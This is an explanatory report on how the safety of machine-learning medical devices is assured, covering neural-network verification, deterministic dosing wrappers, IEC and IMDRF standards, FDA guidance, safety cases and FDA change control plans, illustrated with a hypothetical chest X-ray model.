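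The proof applies to a mathematical model of a patient, which treats the body as a single container that clears vancomycin at a fixed rate. A real patient's kidneys may slow down during treatment, partly because of the vancomycin, and the drug would then build up faster than the proof assumes. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give it into a vein for most severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Finally, the model treats the measured concentration as exact.

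The property also doesn't protect patients from too small a dose. A network that gave every patient a trace of vancomycin would satisfy it, and people could die of infections that the right dose would have cured. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it doses, because they wanted to demonstrate the method. A second property could cover underdosing, but it would need its own proof, and a network might be unable to satisfy both properties for every patient.

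### How large a network can the tools handle?

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the seventh, held in Lisbon. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks and properties set the year before. The table shows a selection of what the competitors had to prove or disprove, not their results.

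| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The controlled system is stable. |
| Filter for medical chatbot messages | About 4,000 | All points in a region around a sentence and its paraphrases get the same class. |
| Predictor of when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000 to 262,000 | Small changes have little effect, the output moves in the right direction, and given input ranges lead to given output ranges. |
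| Vision transformer, a newer type of image network | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range. |
| Older image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The class stays the same after small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values. |

On the competition's main set of problems, the best tool proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,082. How hard a network is to verify depends on the calculations it performs as well as its size. The benchmark's designers had to shrink the vision transformers to two or three layers because the calculations in these models are harder to bound than those in older networks. The medical chatbot entry is less impressive than it looks, because the proof covers only a small filter and not the separate language model that turns each sentence into the numbers the filter reads.

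The tools can also be wrong. Three of the seven gave incorrect answers or failed to support a claimed counterexample, 62 times in total. One tool, which relies on sampling and does not promise a proof, accounted for 55 of these. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the two computers rounded numbers differently. A manufacturer would therefore have to consider its device's hardware as well as the network.

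The X-ray model's 24 million parameters fall within the range in the table, so the firm might be able to prove that the model would still flag a particular X-ray if every pixel changed by up to 1/255. A radiologist could not see such a change, and the proof would cover only that one image and versions of it within this limit. Switching to a portable X-ray machine changes an image far more.

The firm would like to prove that the model flags every X-ray that shows a collapsed lung. This property has the right form, with "all X-rays that show a collapsed lung" as region R, but the tool needs a mathematical description of that region. Writing one would mean writing the missing rule for recognising a collapsed lung. Faster tools will extend existing kinds of proof to larger networks and larger changes, but they can't supply this definition.

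### Putting the model inside ordinary software

A simpler method would give the same guarantee for the vancomycin network. Rearranging the property gives the largest safe dose, (C − c) ÷ k. A programmer could add a line of code that gives the patient the smaller of the network's dose and this limit. The single-dose property would then hold whatever the network did, and the proof about repeated doses would still apply. The limit also has a complete specification, so a reviewer could check it the same way as the infusion pump's comparison function.

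Verifying the network is still useful for rules that compare two inputs, such as the direction rule for insulin, because a check on one output cannot enforce them. It can also show before release that the network rarely or never needs the limit. But where ordinary code can calculate a safe range for each output, a limit takes less work and still works after the network is retrained.

Salay and Czarnecki similarly recommend that, if some of a component's safety requirements can be completely specified, developers consider moving those into a programmed part and leaving only the rest to the learned model.

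UpDoc, a phone application that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, appears to be built this way. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the design as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same inputs, which would also be true of many neural networks. The important word is therefore "protocol", because it means that a clinician sets the rules in advance.

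The public record supports the inside half of this description. According to the company's summary, which FDA published with its clearance letter, UpDoc determines its instructions "based solely on a treatment protocol defined by the prescribing healthcare provider". The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and how doses are adjusted. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, no adjustment may exceed 20% up or down. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service as parts of the device, and requires certain future changes to "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic".

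FDA probably cleared a language model as part of this device, but this is not certain. Both documents mention entering data by voice or chat, but neither mentions a language model. In June 2026 UpDoc announced that FDA had cleared its software with language models that talk to patients. The law firm McGuireWoods linked the announcement to the December clearance, but Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautioned that it might refer to a newer one.

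Innolitics argues that if the software includes a learned model, the main danger is now that the model passes the wrong facts to the protocol, rather than that it invents an insulin dose. If a patient reports a glucose level of 95 mg/dL and the software records 195, the protocol may raise the dose, which would be correct for the number it received. The default limit would allow an increase from 20 units to 24, and three such increases would bring the dose to about 35, unless the clinician had set a lower maximum.

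This error is easier to test for than a missed diagnosis. The specification for recording a number is complete, since the software must store the number the patient gave, and a tester can check this without medical training. Patients can avoid the problem by connecting a glucose meter. Symptoms are harder, because the lock works only if the software recognises that "I feel a bit off" reports a symptom. The company tested the software under IEC 62304 and studied whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. The public summaries give no error rate for voice or chat entry.

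### Why this does little for a diagnostic classifier

Surrounding a model with specified software suits devices whose final action has a calculable safe range, such as a drug dose, and models that only collect information for a fixed protocol. Innolitics considers dose calculators and care-plan reminders good candidates, and open-ended diagnosis a poor one. Even for a drug dose, a software limit on the dose controls only the worst case. Tightening the limit rules out more harmful doses but leaves the model less freedom to help.

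The X-ray device outputs a judgement, which has no safe range. Ordinary code can reject an X-ray of a hand, refuse an image that is too blurred, or warn that a patient is younger than anyone in the test set. These checks are useful because they keep the model away from images it was not built for. But when a good-quality chest X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung gets a score of 0.2, the surrounding code has nothing to compare the score with.

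For cars, Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing a requirement that can't be fully specified with a stricter one that can. For example, a car that stops for every obstacle will also stop for every pedestrian. The equivalent for a model that prioritises chest X-rays would be to flag every X-ray, which would leave the reading list in its original order. A second learned model could check the first, but it wouldn't have a complete specification either, and it might miss the same patients.

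## Do the newer machine-learning standards ask for evidence about the model or for more process?

Written rules and ordinary code can keep unsuitable images away from the X-ray model, but showing that it recognises a collapsed lung takes evidence about how the trained model behaves. Standards bodies and regulators have been writing documents on machine learning in medical devices for several years. A manufacturer could thoroughly document its data, design choices and reviews and still have a model that misses a third of collapsed lungs. That manufacturer would struggle to meet some of the newer documents but could satisfy others.

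### The second edition of IEC 62304

IEC has tried twice to write a second edition of its software standard. The first attempt stalled because the main parties could not agree, according to drafting team member Christian Kaestner in Jama Software's webinar *IEC 62304 Edition 2*. The Johner Institute says that draft was withdrawn around the start of 2022. For the second attempt, the team works from a two- or three-page design specification and tries not to stray from it, so that the project does not stall again. In 2025 it sent national committees the first full text, called a committee draft, and received just under 1,500 comments.

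The draft revision of IEC 62304 replaces safety classes A, B and C with two "process rigour levels". Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and level II to classes B and C. According to Kaestner and Furlong's *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, software qualifies for level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm is negligible. The draft also rewords the assumption that software will fail. Manufacturers must assume that their software contains defects, but they may argue that the defects are unlikely to cause a failure.

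Controls outside the software still count, so the X-ray manufacturer could again cite the radiologist as a reason for the lower level. It might also try to cite the model's measured error rate, but that argument would be as weak as it is under the present classes. Level II adds static code review (examining code without running it), which is useful for the ordinary code but reveals nothing about what the model's 24 million parameters have learned.

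The machine-learning content seems to have shrunk as the draft developed. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) described an AI development life cycle with its own phases. Kaestner and Furlong list a requirement to plan any AI work and an annex of guidance, with algorithms and data management left to separate standards. The planning requirement may be dropped too. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a vendor's guide, the German engineering association VDE reported in July 2026 that the AI material was in an annex with no new mandatory requirements.

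IEC's proposed scope includes software with machine learning but excludes data quality and "validation of emergent characteristics or functionality". Recognising a collapsed lung is such a function, because it emerges from training and no designer wrote it down. Assessors would still judge conformity by inspecting the required documents and assessing the firm's processes and tasks, so the manufacturer with the poor model could conform.

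Jama Software calls the small role of AI a deliberate design choice, and there are good reasons for it. IEC 62304 has always left validation of the finished device to other standards. A text that takes more than a decade to revise is also poorly suited to test methods that change every few years. But as a result, a declaration of conformity to the new edition would give a hospital little more information about a learned model than a declaration to the old one.

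IEC forecast publication of the new edition of IEC 62304 for October 2028, which the Johner Institute thought optimistic. In July the institute expected a second committee draft within weeks and a final draft in 2028. Until the new edition is published, firms can declare conformity only to the existing one. Manufacturers may also hear that the new edition is already in force. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* announced publication for 12 August 2026 and stated that the final draft stage had begun in May. The IEC project record kept by Serbia's national standards body does not support these dates. The latest stage it lists is the approval of a working draft for registration as a committee draft, on 25 April 2025, which normally comes before a draft for voting and a final draft.

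### Separate standards for testing the model

IEC is preparing other standards that deal more directly with the model's behaviour. One of them, IEC 63450, covers the testing of medical devices that use machine learning. A draft was open for public comment until 24 September 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's entry for it, *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). DIN notes that a test laboratory could apply the standard instead of the manufacturer, so someone with less interest in the result could run the tests.

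IEC 63521 is about performance evaluation. BSI's *Machine Learning-enabled Medical Device* describes a common process for evaluating a device's scientific validity and its technical and clinical performance, including after release. Comments on a draft closed in August 2025, according to ISS's *Machine learning-enabled medical device*, the Serbian record. IEC PAS 63621, a specification on data, came out in 2026. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), a distributor's summary, lists labelling, bias and dataset version tracking among the specification's topics. Most of these topics concern controls on how a firm prepares its evidence.

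IEC 63524 is the closest match to the running example. It covers performance tests for software that analyses lung images, including chest X-rays. DIN Media's *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists it as a draft for voting. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 63524:2025* (2025), the draft should help manufacturers and independent laboratories label test images, analyse bias and estimate how many cases they need.

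A shared test method like this would have made Epic's and the Michigan team's results for the sepsis model easier to compare. It would also expose the manufacturer with the poor model, because following the method requires running the model. Somebody would still have to decide whether finding two thirds of collapsed lungs is good enough.

### What regulators ask manufacturers to show

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where the FDA and other national regulators agree on common approaches, published ten principles of good machine learning practice (N88) in 2025. Some concern how a team works. The team should understand the intended use, draw on several disciplines, follow good engineering and security practice, and choose a model that suits the data and the purpose. Others concern the quality of the evidence: representative patients, test data independent of the training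 data, and labels fit for purpose.

The remaining principles cover the device's behaviour and the information given to users. Testing should demonstrate how the device performs in clinically relevant conditions, and the assessment should include the people who use it as well as the model. Firms should monitor released models, manage the risks of retraining and give users clear, essential information. These principles are sensible, and a firm that followed them would discover if its model missed a third of collapsed lungs. But none of them sets a minimum level of performance, so the firm could demonstrate a sensitivity of 67%, report it clearly and still have followed all ten.

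IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft known as N93, expands the principles into eight steps, from planning to withdrawing the device from use. In the planning step, manufacturers consider whether a rule-based system would suffice instead of a learned model. They also choose performance measures, acceptance criteria and statistical methods. They test the finished model on separate data to see whether it works beyond the setting in which they built it. They then test its robustness with unusual or noisy inputs, and may ask a team to search for weaknesses (red teaming).

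The draft also links the amount of evidence to how well people understand the model. IMDRF suggests that a less explainable model may need more clinical evaluation before clinicians trust it. A firm that lacks a full scientific reason to expect its chosen inputs to predict a disease could compensate by validating the model on a wide variety of datasets. IEC 62304, by contrast, requires nothing extra from a firm that cannot usefully inspect a network.

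Some of the advice would apply directly to the X-ray device. When a device supports a human decision, IMDRF recommends studying the performance of the clinician and the model together. It warns that over-reliance may develop over time and may not show up in testing or early use. It also mentions "silent" testing, in which the device runs in a real hospital but clinicians don't see its output. This would show how well the model performs on that hospital's patients and scanners, but it could not show how often radiologists overlook unflagged images, because they would have no flags to rely on.

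IMDRF's draft lists three considerations for deciding whether measured performance is adequate: how serious the condition is, whether other steps in the workflow can catch errors, and how directly the output leads to treatment. For the X-ray device, the first is a reason to require better performance, because a collapsed lung can kill, but the second is a reason to accept less, because a radiologist reads every image. The draft gives no method for weighing the two and recommends only that the manufacturer write a clear justification.

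The choice of measure can matter as much as the minimum. An appendix lists common measures without target values, including accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. With the error rates assumed earlier, the X-ray model would be right on 94.9% of images. A model that never flagged anything would be right on 98%, because only 2% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung. The list also includes recall, another name for sensitivity, which would be zero for the model that never flagged anything. A manufacturer could choose either measure, and a reviewer would have to notice if the choice hid poor performance.

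N93 is explicitly neither regulation nor guidance, so nobody can formally fail it. FDA has more power because it can keep a device off the market. In January 2025 it published a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what manufacturers should submit for devices with learned models. The Johner Institute still described the guidance as a draft in November 2026, although it misdates the publication to January 2026.

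According to the institute's summary, the draft covers how the firm collected, labelled and used its data, how it developed the model, and how it will monitor performance after release. It also covers the design of validation studies and the model's performance in subgroups of patients. A reviewer would learn about the 20 portable X-rays from the subgroup results. The institute finds little specific to AI in the section on risk management. The agency's reviewers still judge whether a result is good enough, so the manufacturer with the poor model would have to show its 67% to someone who can reject it.

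### Europe finishes the management standard first

European device law already requires evidence about a device's behaviour. For example, the manufacturer of a diagnostic device must show the device's sensitivity and specificity, whether or not it contains a learned model. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, adds further duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the Johner Institute, these include most medical devices that use machine learning, because a notified body, which is an independent assessor, must examine most of them before sale.

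Those duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the start date of the high-risk duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Manufacturers can meet many of the Act's requirements by following European standards. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a firm that complies with it is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. The first of these standards is EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies, notes that the standard is not specific to any sector. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system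 for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its listing on 14 October 2026.

The manufacturer with the poor model could have a good quality management system. The standards on model behaviour are less far along. In November 2026 the Johner Institute listed those on accuracy and dataset quality as working drafts, and the one on robustness as a draft under consultation. A standard for evaluating computer vision, which would matter for X-rays, was still a draft. An international standard on formal methods for checking the robustness of neural networks is available, but the EU has not confirmed that firms will need to follow it.

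Requirements for running a company may have come first because they can be much the same for a bank and a device manufacturer, whereas accuracy means something different for a loan decision and an X-ray. The 2028 date leaves time for the other standards, but a general standard on accuracy will probably have to leave the figures to each manufacturer too.

The Johner Institute complains that there are too many of these standards, that they overlap, and that they lack test criteria with a yes-or-no answer. It has an interest in criticizing them because it sells advice to manufacturers and promotes its own guideline, but the complaint fits most of the documents above. ISO/TS 24971-2, the risk management specification, also lacks yes-or-no test criteria.

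The institute thinks auditors should ask why the manufacturer believes it used enough training data, what makes it think the outputs are not correct by chance, and whether another model would have done better. The manufacturer has to answer with reasons, not just point to a completed procedure, and the auditor has to judge whether those reasons are good.

### Arguing from evidence in a safety case

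A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "using this device in these hospitals does not lead to an unacceptable number of missed collapsed lungs". The people making the case divide this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result. They also state the argument's assumptions.

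Safety cases are well established in British nuclear power and offshore oil, and the health service in England requires a clinical safety case for health software. FDA recommended safety cases for infusion pumps in 2014. A safety case can use the records that standards already require, such as test reports, but it must also explain why each piece of evidence supports the claim it is cited for. With a process standard, the committee has already decided which records matter, and the firm does not have to defend that choice.

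*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) sets out a method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. The method has six stages, and the developer can return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. Each stage includes activities, records and a template for the corresponding part of the argument.

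| Stage | What the developer does | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the whole system's safety requirements the model must meet, and in what setting. | The model and the radiologists together may miss at most 20 of 2,000 collapsed lungs a year. The model must do its share. |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns that share into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and checks that they are the right ones. | Sensitivity is at least 90%, on portable as well as fixed machines. |
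| 3. Data | Writes requirements for the data and builds separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. | The sets include enough portable images, with labels confirmed by CT where possible. |
| 4. Model learning | Trains and selects a model, records the reasons for each choice, and tests it internally. | The team trains ten versions and explains why it chose one. |
| 5. Verification | Has people sufficiently independent of the developers check the model against the requirements, using data the developers have not seen. | Another team measures sensitivity at hospitals that supplied no training images. |
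| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model, tests the complete system in realistic conditions, and plans how to detect errors and broken assumptions in use. | The firm measures how often radiologists catch planted misses. |

The early stages would have exposed a problem with the X-ray device's acceptance criterion. At the required sensitivity of 85%, the model would miss 300 of the 2,000 patients. Even if alert radiologists caught 90% of those, 30 patients would still be missed, which exceeds the limit of 20. If radiologists catch 90% of the model's misses, the model must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs to stay within the limit, and if they catch only 70%, it must find about 96.7%.

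The improved model's test result, 92% with a lower end of 88.4%, supports neither figure. To raise the lower end to 90% with the same measured sensitivity, the firm would need about 870 collapsed lungs in the test. A model that finds 92% of them cannot meet a requirement of 96.7%, however many cases are tested. The manufacturer could have made this calculation in its ISO 14971 risk file too, and a careful one would. In a safety case, though, the step from 85% to 20 patients is part of the argument, so a reviewer can see that it is missing.

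AMLAS is an improvement because each stage has to end in a claim about the particular model that somebody else can dispute. But it does not supply the missing rule for recognising a collapsed lung. Its second-stage requirements are still about groups of patients, and fifth-stage verification still depends on the size and quality of the test set. AMLAS is also a process itself, with prescribed activities and records, and a firm could work through all six stages mechanically.

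### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, a model for treating sepsis that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients in intensive care. They built it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to good results over time. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, giving 25 possible combinations. The program learned from hospital records which combination to recommend for each group, with a reward when a patient survived and a penalty when one died.

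That reward did not refer to dangerous doses as such. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used AMLAS to examine what the model might do wrong. They drew on clinical opinion and published research to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. They turned these into unsafe scenarios that a program could look for, each combining a patient's measurements with a dose, such as giving no vasopressor to somebody whose blood pressure is dangerously low. The safety requirement was that the model avoid recommending such doses.

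The researchers used records from a US intensive care database to check the original model's recommendations and doctors' decisions against these scenarios. In three of the four scenarios, the model recommended fewer hazardous doses than the doctors had given. In the fourth, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then trained a new version with a reward that penalized hazardous doses. It was safer by the same measure, and its estimated performance was no worse.

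This is evidence about a model's behaviour, and the analysis led to a change in the model that a review of development records would probably not have prompted. The requirements are also partial specifications, which suit a drug dose, so the team could write them without a complete rule for treating sepsis.

The result is weaker as evidence that the model is safe for patients. Doctors sometimes choose an unusual dose for reasons the records don't contain, such as a decision to stop intensive treatment. The researchers selected the data to limit this problem but could not rule it out. They also had to estimate the model's performance from past patients, none of whom had been treated using it. A penalty only makes the model less likely to recommend a hazardous dose, whereas a limit in ordinary code would block it. Somebody would then have to decide what the patient should get instead.

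The AI Clinician is also easier to examine than most learned models, because a doctor could in principle read all 750 of its recommendations. The X-ray network has no such list. Its equivalent of an unsafe scenario would be "an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung gets a low score". The firm would need labelled images to check for that, so it would again be relying on the test set.

### Do safety cases invite people to argue for what they already believe?

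People who write a safety case usually know the conclusion before they start, because the manufacturer wants to sell the device and the document exists to show that it is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe, which is the purpose of hazard analysis.

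In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case, finished the year before, had failed to deal with the fire risk. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared and approved the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. Their work became paperwork to confirm that assumption. A manufacturer whose model has done well in its own tests could easily adopt the same attitude.

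Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the system write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) describes one later method, in which the people writing a safety case list reasons why each claim might be false and then try to eliminate them. Confidence in a claim depends on how many of those reasons the evidence eliminates. For the X-ray device, the list might include "radiologists catch fewer misses than we assumed" and "the labels omit faint cases".

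Process standards don't avoid the bias either, because people under pressure to get a product approved will produce whatever documents the approval requires. The Johner Institute reports that some firms, even large ones, write two versions of their software requirements, one for auditors and one for developers. Kaestner admits that manufacturers have sometimes used the IEC 62304 clause on older software "to cheat". A set of correctly completed forms may also lack any claim that a critic can challenge, which even a poor safety case contains.

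These replies work best where somebody independent can test the claim. If another team measures sensitivity on images the developers never saw, the developers' optimism matters little. Independence helps less with the choice of hazards, because a test can only reveal a problem somebody thought to test for. In a separate study, *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (2021), Jia and colleagues concentrated on sudden large changes in vasopressor dose. Each dose might be acceptable on its own, so a limit on single doses would not catch the jump between them.

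The AI Clinician study had little independence, because people who had created the model and people who had created AMLAS helped write it. That is normal for a first demonstration, and they did publish the hazards for others to criticise. A regulator reviewing a commercial device would also need reviewers who know the disease and the statistics well enough to propose a hazard the developer had not listed, and who have enough access to the model or its data to test for it.

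## Does an FDA change control plan solve the problem of retraining?

A test result or a safety case describes one version of a model. If the X-ray firm retrains its model on new images, all 24 million parameters can change, and the old evidence may not hold for the new version.

Ordinary change control depends on people being able to see what changed and work out which tests to repeat. Comparing a model's parameter files from before and after retraining shows only that nearly every number is different. The firm can review what went into the retraining, but D'Amour and colleagues found that even models trained on the same data can behave differently.

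Regulatory review can delay the release of a retrained model. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining often could. Most devices with learned models go through the 510(k) route, in which the firm shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that FDA took a median of 151 days to clear such devices in 2024. A firm that retrained every three months would have its next version ready before FDA had decided on the previous one.

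Under a predetermined change control plan, FDA authorises the planned changes and the tests for them in advance, and the firm can then release each change that passes.

### What the law allows

*IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that FDA had accepted some of these plans before Congress explicitly authorised them. Congress did so in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use. FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the firm to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

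Under Section 515C, a firm that wants to show equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its product with the version FDA reviewed, not with a later version that the manufacturer changed under the plan. Changes that FDA has not examined individually therefore do not automatically become the baseline for new products.

FDA gives the practical detail in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued in final form on 4 December. Healthcare Dive reported that it largely matched a 2023 draft but added a section on version control. FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025, on the 18th according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. FDA's web entry for the reissue lists no changes, and the structure seems to be the same. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same routes to market,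 a decision flowchart and example scenarios, all of which the 2024 version had. Some references needed replacing because the 2024 text took its definition of AI from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The details that follow come from the 2024 text.

### The three parts of a plan

A plan consists of a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The protocol has four components. The X-ray entries are invented.

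| Part | What FDA asks for | X-ray device |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen, and whether every hospital gets the same version | Retrain the model once a year to raise its sensitivity. All hospitals get the same version. |
| Protocol: data | How the firm will collect and label new data and keep test data separate | Two radiologists label each new image. A separate team holds the test images. |
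| Protocol: retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | All parameters may change, but the network's design may not. |
| Protocol: performance evaluation | The test, the statistics and the acceptance criteria | On 300 collapsed lungs, the lower bound for sensitivity is at least 85%. Specificity meets its own minimum. |
| Protocol: updates | How the firm will release the new version, inform users and monitor the device | Hospitals receive the new performance figures before they install the update. |
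| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together | Radiologists see more collapsed lungs early. The model may get worse for some patients. |

FDA wants the firm to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If the firm compared each version only with the previous one and allowed sensitivity to fall by two percentage points each time, five updates could lower it by ten points without any of them failing the comparison.

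FDA describes three kinds of change that may suit a plan. A firm can retrain a model to improve its measured performance, extend it to new sources of input such as another make of scanner, or adapt it to a particular group within the patients it already covers. The agency recommends a limited number of specific changes that the firm can verify and validate. Its hypothetical examples show where it draws the line:

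| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray software that flags misplaced feeding tubes | Find more misplaced tubes and work with more makes of X-ray machine | Flag collapsed lungs as well |
| Software that analyses skin lesions for a doctor | Run on smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Use a heat-sensing camera, or give results directly to patients |
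| Monitor that warns when a patient becomes unstable | Give fewer false alarms, with sensitivity staying within a stated margin | Claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retrain for patients with a particular condition | Make the same change, but test it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

In the feeding-tube example, the firm trains the collapsed-lung function on the same images and measures the same sensitivity and specificity, but it still needs a new submission because the plan did not mention that function. Retraining can change every parameter and still stay within the plan. Whether a change stays within the plan depends on what the device is for and how the firm tests it, and hardly at all on how much the model changes internally.

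The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, without a person approving each change. It regards these plans as more complex and suggests that companies set firm limits on how much the model can change.

### When a retrained model fails

If a retrained model fails its acceptance criteria, the firm must record the failure and not implement the change. It may test again if it finds the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. Releasing the failed version would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows FDA to seek a seizure or a court order.

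FDA does not see the results before a release. The firm generates the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it in its own records. When the firm later makes a new submission for another reason, it summarises the changes, but FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The arrangement therefore depends on the firm's quality management system, and for the highest-risk devices FDA must refuse a plan if the firm's manufacturing does not conform to the quality system rules. Process-based assurance suits this arrangement well because an inspector can use dated records to check whether the firm ran the promised test on the promised data, even though the records do not show what the model's parameters do.

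### The X-ray model gets better and worse

Suppose that the firm retrains the X-ray model under the plan and runs the same test again:

| | Current version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| All collapsed lungs | 276 of 300 (92%) | 282 of 300 (94%) |
| Fixed machines | 258 of 280 (92%) | 267 of 280 (95%) |
| Portable machines | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The lower end of the confidence interval for all 300 cases is now about 90.7%, above the required 85%. The model passes, and the firm can release it without asking FDA. But if the measured figures are right, overall sensitivity will fall from about 91% to about 83% at a hospital where 60% of collapsed lungs appear on portable images. The update would do most harm to the sickest patients, for whom a delay is most dangerous.

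The plan's impact assessment mentioned that the model might get worse for some patients, but that warning has no effect unless the protocol includes a test for it. In its list of questions for manufacturers, FDA asks which subgroups they need to evaluate, including groups defined by how the image was taken. An FDA reviewer would therefore have a reason to raise portable machines before authorising the plan, but someone would still have to think of them at that stage.

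Suppose the plan required the model to find at least 17 of the 20 portable cases. The retrained version, which found 15, would fail, and the hospitals would keep the current one, which found 18. But 20 cases are too few for a reliable test. A model that truly finds 90% of portable cases would fail about 13% of the time, and one that truly finds 75% would pass about 23% of the time. The drop from 18 to 15 may also be due to chance. If retraining made no real difference and only three portable answers changed, all three would change in the same direction one time in four.

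The firm could not solve this by applying its usual standard, a lower bound of 85%, to the portable cases, because even a perfect 20 out of 20 has a lower bound of about 84%. A useful subgroup criterion would commit the firm to collecting about 200 portable cases before it releases any update. Collecting that many is expensive, and a regulator can obtain such a commitment most easily while the firm is still waiting for authorisation.

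### Using the same test again

Firms have good reasons to reuse a test set. Collecting and labelling 300 images of collapsed lungs is expensive, and testing two versions of a model on the same images rules out differences between patients as the cause of any difference in scores.

But each time the firm reuses the 300 cases, a pass can become weaker evidence. To reach a lower bound of 85%, a model has to find at least 268 of them. A model whose true sensitivity is only 85% has about a 2% chance of doing so. If the firm tries ten such models and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes rises to about one in six. Real models tend to miss many of the same difficult cases, so the chance would be lower than that, but still higher than for a single model.

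Developers can also learn from the test without meaning to. If they find out that a failed version missed eight patients with a particular kind of implant, they may add images of that implant to the training data. The next version will do better on those eight patients, and perhaps on others like them, but its score will overstate how well it handles problems nobody has looked at. Test sets also go out of date, because a model retrained for new scanners needs a test that includes images from them.

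The FDA asks firms how they will keep developers from learning too much about reused test data, and how newer data will supplement or replace the old. The agency does not limit the number of test attempts. A stricter plan could give the test images to a separate team that reports only "pass" or "fail", allow a fixed number of attempts, and require that a share of the cases be new each time.

### A real update: Fibresolve

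Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which the company developed under that plan.

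The change was larger than ordinary retraining. Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second network of a different type, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can force out after a deep breath). The device combines the two networks' results, and uses version 1 if the extra information is missing.

Both versions read scans from the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease.

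| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |

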